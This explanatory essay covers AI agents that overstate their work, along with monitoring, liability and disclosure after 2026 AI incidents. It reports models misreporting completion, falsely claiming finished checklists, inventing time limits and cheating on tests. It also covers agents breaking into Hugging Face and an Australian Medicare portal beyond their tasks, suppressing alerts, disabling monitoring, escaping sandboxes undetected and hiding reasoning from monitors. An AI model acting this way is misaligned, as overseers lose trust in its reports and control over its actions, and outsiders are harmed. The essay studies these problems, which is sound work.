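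In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented the old code as deliberately kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old code, and it removed only part of it, again without mentioning the rest.

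Greenblatt tried to force the agents to be thorough by giving them a checklist and letting them stop only after stating that they had completed every item. Agents sometimes stated this falsely. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, they sometimes blamed time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt's countermeasures eventually solved about 80% of one part of the problem and about half of another, but he had to tailor them by hand and they slowed the work down.

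Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often, but Greenblatt saw it cheat more. On some sets of very hard tasks, it cheated well over half the time. Once, after several agents had tried different ways to raise a score, he asked another agent to describe and combine their methods. One method was blatant cheating. The agent did not make this clear until he asked, and then it said so immediately. By then he had wasted time improving a combination that included the cheat.

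Greenblatt attributes apparent-success-seeking to a mix of habits that scored well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning. He does not think these models have a secret plan. In the forum discussion of the Redwood Research essay, a critic listed worse behaviour that current models do not show, such as strategically covering up mistakes or subverting safety tests.

The essay is one person's account and contains few numbers. Greenblatt gives his agents unusually hard tasks and leaves them alone for unusually long. He expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. The kind of work he was doing changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so his comparison of the two models is weak. Other users told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

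Developers' own tests have found similar behaviour under more controlled conditions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites results for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task on 29%. These tests are deliberately extreme, since the only honest response is to report failure.

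### Why grading would produce it

Greenblatt thinks the most likely cause is how hard-to-check tasks are graded during training. According to a summary by Ronny Fernandez, who recommended the essay on the forum LessWrong, training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. Otherwise, both earn the same reward, and looking successful usually takes less effort.

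Suppose an honest model completes 60 of 100 hard tasks and reports failing the other 40. A dishonest model completes 55 but reports success on all 100. The grader gives a point for each apparent success and catches 15 of the 45 false reports. The honest model scores 60, while the dishonest one scores 55 + 30 = 85, so training strengthens the dishonest behaviour.

The honest model would score higher only if the grader caught more than 40 of the 45 false reports. If the grader also deducted a point for each false report it caught, it would need to catch only 21. A program that runs code against good tests may easily catch that many, but a reviewer reading a long research report may not. Better grading can therefore stop models from rigging coding tests without making them any less likely to overstate the findings of a market study.

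The same reasoning explains why a model can seem decent in conversation but mislead people about its work. Fernandez points out that people can fairly easily check whether a model's answer to a moral question sounds reasonable. Such answers are therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves when nobody can check the result.

Greenblatt's explanation is partly guesswork. He is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers corrected the grading on their existing training tasks. He also reports that models barely seem to try on conceptual questions and essays, a related problem that probably has partly separate causes.

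### Is the behaviour disappearing?

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer.

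The forecasts run until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability. In one exercise, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

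The forum commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* found signs in Anthropic's report on those models that Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved to finish tasks, for instance by working around safety filters. Fable 5.2 still cheated in peralice's November tests. The behaviour had therefore not virtually disappeared by December 2026, although Greenblatt's 70% forecast could still come true. Most of this evidence concerns cheating on tasks with a checkable answer, and there is much less about overselling, which Greenblatt was less sure would improve.

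### Four ways to fix it where it pays

AI companies want agents that can do AI research, and an agent that oversells its experiments is a poor researcher. Greenblatt therefore expects companies to deal with the problem well enough to automate the research that makes models more capable. He outlines four ways they might do this, and the benefit to other work depends on which they use.

| What the company does | Likely effect on hard-to-check work |
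|---|---|
| Collects good training data and grades for the research tasks it cares about, which are fairly easy to check | Little improvement, except on similar research |
| Concentrates on research with easily measured results and makes agents extremely good at improving them | None |
| Develops ways to help people grade harder work, as long as experts mostly agree on what a good answer is | Some improvement, but not enough to trust agents with the hardest questions |
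| Finds general methods that make good behaviour on checkable tasks carry over to all tasks | Probably solves most or all of the problem, unless the model is scheming |

A flight-booking company could take the first route by training its agent on whether a valid ticket exists. This would end false bookings, but the agent might still claim to have compared every fare when it had stopped at the first acceptable one. The fourth route could fix both problems. But Greenblatt thinks general methods would by default do little about scheming, in which a model secretly works towards other aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model could behave well on every task used to judge the method.

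A company that took either of the first two routes could have very profitable research agents and still sell an agent that oversells a market study. Greenblatt also thinks companies may handle the problem badly even by their own commercial standards.

Greenblatt worries most about research on AI safety, which involves more judgement that is hard to check than research on making models more capable. If companies fix overselling mainly where results are easy to measure, safety research could fall further behind. He advises researchers who care about safety to work on the cases that are hardest to check, because companies will probably fix the easier ones anyway. On his view, outside money adds little to work on honest coding agents and much more to work on honest research agents.

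### What customers can point to

Fernandez argues that AI companies mostly fix problems their customers can clearly point to. Apparent-success-seeking affects work where customers can't clearly point to the problem, so there is relatively little market pressure to fix it.

Fernandez also raises the objection that someone who switched to a model without this fault might find all their apps nicer and easier to use. They would probably notice the change even if they couldn't name a particular improvement, and might stay with the new model.

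How much this helps depends on the size of the difference. Suppose 50% of a customer's projects with one model turn out badly, compared with 10% with another. By a standard statistical calculation, the customer would need about 17 projects with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 20% and 10%, the customer would need about 200 with each. A large company might do that many projects before the next model came out, but a single programmer probably would not.

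The customer also has to learn eventually which projects went badly, and at least one rival has to sell a better model. A business can learn that its app is unpleasant to use, but it may not learn that a market study was misleading, because it can't see how it would have done with a more honest one. Fernandez accepts that market pressure is weaker in such cases and considers this a good reason to work on the problem.

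### Keeping the models whose faults do not show

Developers under market pressure can also misjudge what they have fixed. Suppose a company trains 100 candidate models. Twenty have no serious fault, 60 have a fault that appears in tests or customer complaints, and 20 have a fault that appears in neither. The company discards the 60 models with visible faults. Half of the remaining 40 are faulty, but none has shown a fault in tests or complaints.

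Discarding the visibly faulty models raised the share of sound models from 20% to 50%. But all the remaining faults are hidden, up from a quarter before, so the company would learn nothing new by running the same tests again.

A company may retrain a faulty model instead of discarding it. Suppose it starts with 20 sound models, 60 with visible faults and 20 with hidden faults. If retraining fixes 40 of the 60 but teaches the other 20 to misbehave only where nobody checks, the company ends up with 60 sound models and 40 with hidden faults. The share of sound models has grown, but the number with hidden faults has doubled. More competition would give the company a stronger reason to remove visible faults, but would not help it find the hidden ones.

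The company could learn more from a different kind of test. If the test caught half of the hidden faults, the company could discard another 10 of the 40 remaining models, and 20 of the 30 left would be sound. But this test would lose value too if the company trained its models to pass it, as can happen with automated audits. In a small example from Greenblatt's own projects, separate reviewers seemed to become worse at judging the result when his agents used regular reviews to decide what to work on.

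He also describes a version of the problem with two stages of selection. During training, a model that games its graders gets higher scores. The company then chooses between training methods by how the finished models behave with customers. A model can pass both stages by gaming the graders in training and behaving well afterwards. The good behaviour may be genuine if the gaming doesn't carry over to real use. But a scheming model that wanted to gain power later would have reasons to act the same way, and no one could tell the difference from its behaviour with customers.

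### Can anyone still look inside?

If good and bad models behave alike, outsiders need evidence other than behavior to tell them apart. So far the most convenient has been the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they act. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and chain of thought. The monitor might detect a plan to fake a test result before the agent carries it out.

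In its July study, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Asking models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating either. When AISI asked about actions it had classed as cheating, the models said the actions were wrong less than half the time, although some may have misunderstood the rules. Greenblatt found that his agents disclosed more when asked, perhaps because his questions were narrower, such as whether they had followed all the instructions.

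Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing has less need to write down a plan that would expose it.

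Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this struggle as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were told to leave the content out, so the test does not show how often they do this unprompted.

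A third experiment asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

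In May, AISI used interviews with 25 experts to set out how oversight of AI might deteriorate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) later reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models solve more problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give models more control over what their reasoning shows. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

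AI companies compete to make several of these changes, because better prediction and more reinforcement learning produce more capable models. Greater capability incidentally made AI-written code somewhat more secure, but these changes have the harmful side effect of making the models' faults harder to find.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. Customers would hardly notice such training, but companies still have some reason to do it, because they use monitors to control their own agents, and OpenAI treats monitoring as a central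 part of its case that its systems are safe.

### Safety research that misleads without meaning to

Some researchers hope to use AI agents for alignment research, with each generation of models helping to make the next one safe. The developer would be the customer for this work and would find it very hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that the plan could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no agent intends to deceive.

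Such an assessment estimates how likely a new model is to be scheming. Researchers cannot safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious damage, so they must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the model. People often get such judgments wrong. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

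Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of it may depend on arguments people can't follow.

Even sound studies can together support a false conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about 0.1%. If they instead all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every study will clear the model if it is false, that chance rises to about 10%. Agents built on the same model and trained on the same data are especially likely to share assumptions.

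Human researchers also make errors and share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect agents to be worse but no measurements. In most fields, later experiments or failures in practice would eventually expose a mistake. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

Honest mistakes that customers cannot detect complicate the claim that competition fixes reliability failures. Wei Dai, commenting on Greenblatt's essay, suggests that such mistakes may be more dangerous than apparent-success-seeking. People can see models overselling easy work and demand a fix. Once developers had fixed that, agents might try hard to solve alignment, fail, and produce solutions that looked right to everyone, including themselves. Competition would do little to fix this reliability failure, because no customer could tell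 anything was wrong.

Evaluators can expose such errors by giving agents questions whose answers somebody already knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, and comparing the agent's conclusions with the real results. They also suggest having one team hide errors in research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them.

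## What happens when an AI's failure harms outsiders?

A customer who discovers that a market study was misleading can stop paying for such studies, but an outsider harmed by an AI system has no payments to stop. Three incidents from 2026 show how developers responded when their AI systems harmed people who had never bought them.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, often publicly under the victim's post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

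Users had asked for these outputs, as with the intimate images that Bengio and colleagues describe, so the case tests only the economic reasoning about who bears the harm.

Victims noticed immediately and complained in public. X first responded on 9 January by limiting Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In early February, Reuters journalists found that Grok would often still make such images, including when they told it the person had not consented.

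### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using exercises on closed-off computers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Many had been given impossible exercises, and they seem to have broken in mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises so that they could fake a pass. This was a goal-stability failure because the agents were aiming for a passing score instead of trying to solve the assigned exercises.

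Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's own security alerts led it to discover the connection on 19 and 20 July, and that it informed Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem from Hugging Face. On either account, Hugging Face noticed the attack first but couldn't trace it to its source until OpenAI came forward.

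OpenAI could have noticed much earlier, because one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's own customers lost neither data nor service. They were also better protected than outsiders, because OpenAI's commercial products include instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that reduce misbehaviour, and the company had not applied these to the hacking tests. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

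OpenAI had a reason to remove some safeguards: it wanted to know what the models could do without them. That doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning, since monitoring would hardly have interfered with the measurement. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

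The company's response was expensive. It paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

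OpenAI began these changes before any court or regulator ordered them. It was under heavy public pressure, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more details. But OpenAI was also protecting itself, because its agents had taken full control of a group of its own research computers between 13 and 19 July. An attack that harmed only outsiders might have produced a weaker response.

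The changes have not solved the problem. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and turned off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Despite the pause, OpenAI had its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale by September.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach happened earlier but took much longer to become public. On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, a task that involved no hacking. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

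OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI had sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September. (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July as the date of the breach, but the documents say 19 June.)

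The agent did not take any individual's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), but said the delay in reporting the breach was utterly unacceptable. Australian security agencies had not detected the breach, and probably nobody would have found out about it if OpenAI had not searched its old records.

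| Question | Grok's images | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered? | People in the photographs, including children | The platform and some of its users | The Australian government, slightly |
| Who noticed first? | Victims and other users of X | Hugging Face | OpenAI, while reviewing old records |
| How long before the public knew the cause? | Days | About 10 days | 96 days |
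| What did the developer change? | Charged for the tool on X, then blocked some edits | Paused some training and added monitoring and isolation | Introduced a system for disclosing such incidents |
| Who made it change? | Mainly governments | Mainly its own managers, amid bad publicity | Unclear, since OpenAI announced the system shortly before the news broke |

In each case the developer changed something within weeks of the public learning the cause. Replit reacted even faster when its agent deleted a customer's database. The larger difference is that a customer who loses a database knows at once what happened and whom to blame, whereas Australia knew neither for almost three months.

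### Did customers leave?

There is little sign that the Grok images drove customers or investors away from xAI. Some individual users may have left in protest. But on 6 January, with the images already in the news, xAI announced that investors had put $20 billion into the company. Six days later, while regulators were opening investigations, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks, making it xAI's largest new customer.

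OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it lost business because of the break-in. Its customers had no damage of their own to complain about. A company choosing a coding agent might reasonably worry that the agent would attack other firms' computers and that it would have to pay for the damage. But it could also conclude that the fault lay in OpenAI's tests, since the commercial version had better safeguards.

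Companies can choose to give up performance to protect outsiders. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it less useful to criminals. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which means it failed twice as many tasks. The change made the model less useful to customers who use AI to test their own defences, while most of the people protected will never deal with Moonshot.

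The sacrifice was limited, because Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download the model, which it did in November. A company can't monitor or filter a model that runs on someone else's computer, so it has to build any lasting safeguard into the model itself. Moonshot may also have hoped to reassure foreign governments that were considering restrictions on Chinese AI. Even so, no customer complaint or court order seems to have forced the decision, and competition did not prevent it. The change concerned misuse, though, so it is weak evidence about whether Moonshot would give up as much to correct a model's own goals.

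### Making the developer pay

Liability law can give a developer a financial reason to protect people who aren't its customers. A victim who wins in court recovers the loss from whoever caused it, so harm to outsiders costs the developer money. In the earlier example of Defect B, a costly hidden fault, holding the maker liable for all the harm was enough by itself to make the repair worthwhile.

Most claims by outsiders harmed by an AI depend on negligence, so the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so the victim doesn't have to prove what happened inside a private lab. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a 2026 suit that includes both kinds of claim. The harms cited include a mass shooting at Florida State University,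 whose accused gunman allegedly used ChatGPT. In the complaint, Florida blames OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". No court judgment under either theory has yet established how far an AI developer is liable for harm its agents cause to outsiders.

A more basic limit is that no company can pay damages larger than its worth. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1,000 billion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. The company can lose only the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss is just $20 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be worth ten times its cost to society but only a fifth of its cost to the company. Takata's bankruptcy after its airbag recall shows that much smaller harms can also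 exceed what a company is able to pay.

Liability also works poorly when the harm is small. Marles said the data the Australian agent took was "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. Compensation would be close to nothing, even though an agent breaking into a government computer without being asked is a serious warning.

Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant, could in principle deal with both problems. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes using them after near misses. A developer would pay for the accident and also for the disaster it might have become, because the developer could not pay for such a disaster if it happened.

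For example, suppose a test programme has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs outsiders $10 million. It also has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion more than the company can pay. The unpaid harm averages $1 million a year. To collect that amount through damages for the smaller accidents, which happen once a century on average, a court would have to add $1 million / 0.01 = $100 million to the damages for each one.

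A court would need to estimate the 0.01% to set the sum, and nobody can do that reliably. Punitive damages also normally require proof of malice or recklessness, so judges or legislators would have to change the rules to adopt Weil's proposal. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in the example would be ten times. The Supreme Court allows higher multiples where outrageous conduct causes little financial loss, which might help in a case like Medicare, but no court appears to have used punitive damages in this way against an AI developer.

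### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in a case that doesn't depend on any one victim's losses. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is almost the definition of a third-party cost.

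The state claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. If a judge agrees, the state can get an order to stop the danger without first calculating everyone's losses. The state's other claim is that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

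The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations that California is suing. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the judge instead counted each person OpenAI misled, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost more than the penalties.

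OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI has produced since July, Boone reports. Fifteen states have also jointly demanded more information about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The California suit is less than a month old and can't explain OpenAI's main changes, which were made well before it began. It may still affect how carefully other developers run their tests.

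### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can turn the risk of a future accident into a yearly cost for the developer. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, an insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. Monitoring that halved the risk would cut the next premium by about $5 million, even if the accident would not have happened for decades. An insurer that must pay for accidents also has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

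This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk, and it has few past AI accidents to go on. It must also be able to pay the claims. House fires in different towns mostly happen independently, but thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model and suffer from the same fault on the same day. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

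An insurance exclusion leaves a business that uses an agent to pay for the harm the agent causes. That could make businesses more careful about which agents they buy, which would put some competitive pressure on developers to reduce harm to outsiders. But a small company without insurance may be unable to pay its victims anything. Large developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources gave a lower figure.

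Shavell pointed out that companies that could not pay for a disaster also have little reason to insure against one, because they would be buying protection mainly for other people. Governments solve this for drivers by requiring liability insurance. They could require AI developers to carry it too, but would have to find insurers willing to sell it. So far, insurers' exclusions have changed who carries the risk, and there is little evidence that premiums have made any large developer safer.

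### Duties to disclose

Fines and lawsuits work only if someone finds out about the failure. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the Medicare breach met that condition, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might cover some cases like these.

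Outside California, companies could often choose whether to report a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was then at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027, along with a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. A company that would prefer to report breaches anyway has good reason to support the law, because its rivals would have to report theirs too.

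A duty to report covers only what the company knows. Of the 83 days before OpenAI told Australia about the breach, up to 54 passed before its staff had recorded it. A 15-day deadline starting from that record would have got the news to Australia about two weeks sooner, but could not have shortened the time before the breach was recorded. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also have more to report than one that doesn't look. California is using OpenAI's own admissions against it in court, which may lead other developers to keep fewer records. A disclosure law therefore needs to require monitoring too, or at least punish concealment much more heavily than the incident.

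Disclosure has already changed some behaviour. In September, OpenAI introduced a system for tracking, investigating and publishing cases where its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. But it did so voluntarily, and it decides which cases to publish.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

An outside auditor can look for failures that a company has missed or would prefer not to report. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

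Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will be choosing auditors a month before it is settled what the auditors should check. Companies may prefer lenient auditors, as drivers in New York preferred garages that passed their cars. The first deadline has not arrived, and so far the Accord has produced only promises and preparations. It may do more once the standards exist, especially if customers or insurers start asking for the auditors' reports.

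The Hugging Face investigation shows how much an auditor's access matters. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own computers. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

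METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less need to worry about being invited back.

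METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour.

Both companies have moved some way towards this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

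Bank examiners have legal authority, while these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine. Still, permanent access lets them look for problems before an outsider gets hurt, which a lawsuit can't do. METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In November it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. Five days after METR published its estimate of the acceleration, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the corresponding threshold in its safety policy, though it attributed the decision to its expectations for future models. METR's work may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic did not say so.

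## If reliability comes first, is a wrong goal easier or harder to correct?

AI agents are becoming more dependable, so evaluators inside AI companies will increasingly have to look for wrong goals in agents that make few ordinary mistakes. Such an agent might be easier to correct because its misbehaviour would follow a pattern, or harder because it would rarely make a mistake that revealed its goal. Neither possibility matters much if advanced AI will mostly fail erratically, as some researchers expect.

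### The case that AI will fail erratically

Hägele and colleagues ask whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal. In summer 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They measured what share of the error came from bias (a model's consistent mistakes) and what share from variance (the scatter of its answers).

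| Test | What the models or people did | What happened to the share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Rose as models reasoned for longer |
| SWE-bench | Repaired real software, which the researchers checked with automatic tests | Rose as models took more actions |
| Safety questions | Answered questions about matters such as being switched off | Generally rose as models reasoned for longer |
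| Artificial search task | Small models imitated a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | Rose with each step, and was higher in larger models |
| Survey | Eleven people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations, some by intelligence and the rest by coherence | Not measured, but entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence |

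Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the first result. The researchers therefore also compared the shorter half of the answers to each question with the longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate but much more scattered.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or slightly more scattered.

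Averaging several answers helped, as the theory predicts, because it divides the variance by the number of answers, though it doesn't change the bias. The scattering model in the earlier quiz example had a squared bias of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, so variance made up 80% of its error. Averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.12, or half of the remaining error, and averaging 32 would cut it to 0.015, or about 11% of what remained.

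The artificial search task bears most directly on which problem developers will solve first. The models' bias fell much faster than their variance as they grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it over many steps. If real agents develop in the same way, wrong goals should disappear before unreliability does. But every training example in that task pointed towards the right objective, so the experiment didn't test what happens when training rewards the wrong thing, as it did for the flight-booking agent that falsely reports success.

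In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues say their results make it less likely that AI will coherently pursue goals nobody trained it for. They think people should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training objectives. Most of the goal-stability failures that developers have reported so far involve reward hacking or badly chosen objectives, so the results offer little reassurance about them.

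### What the critics say

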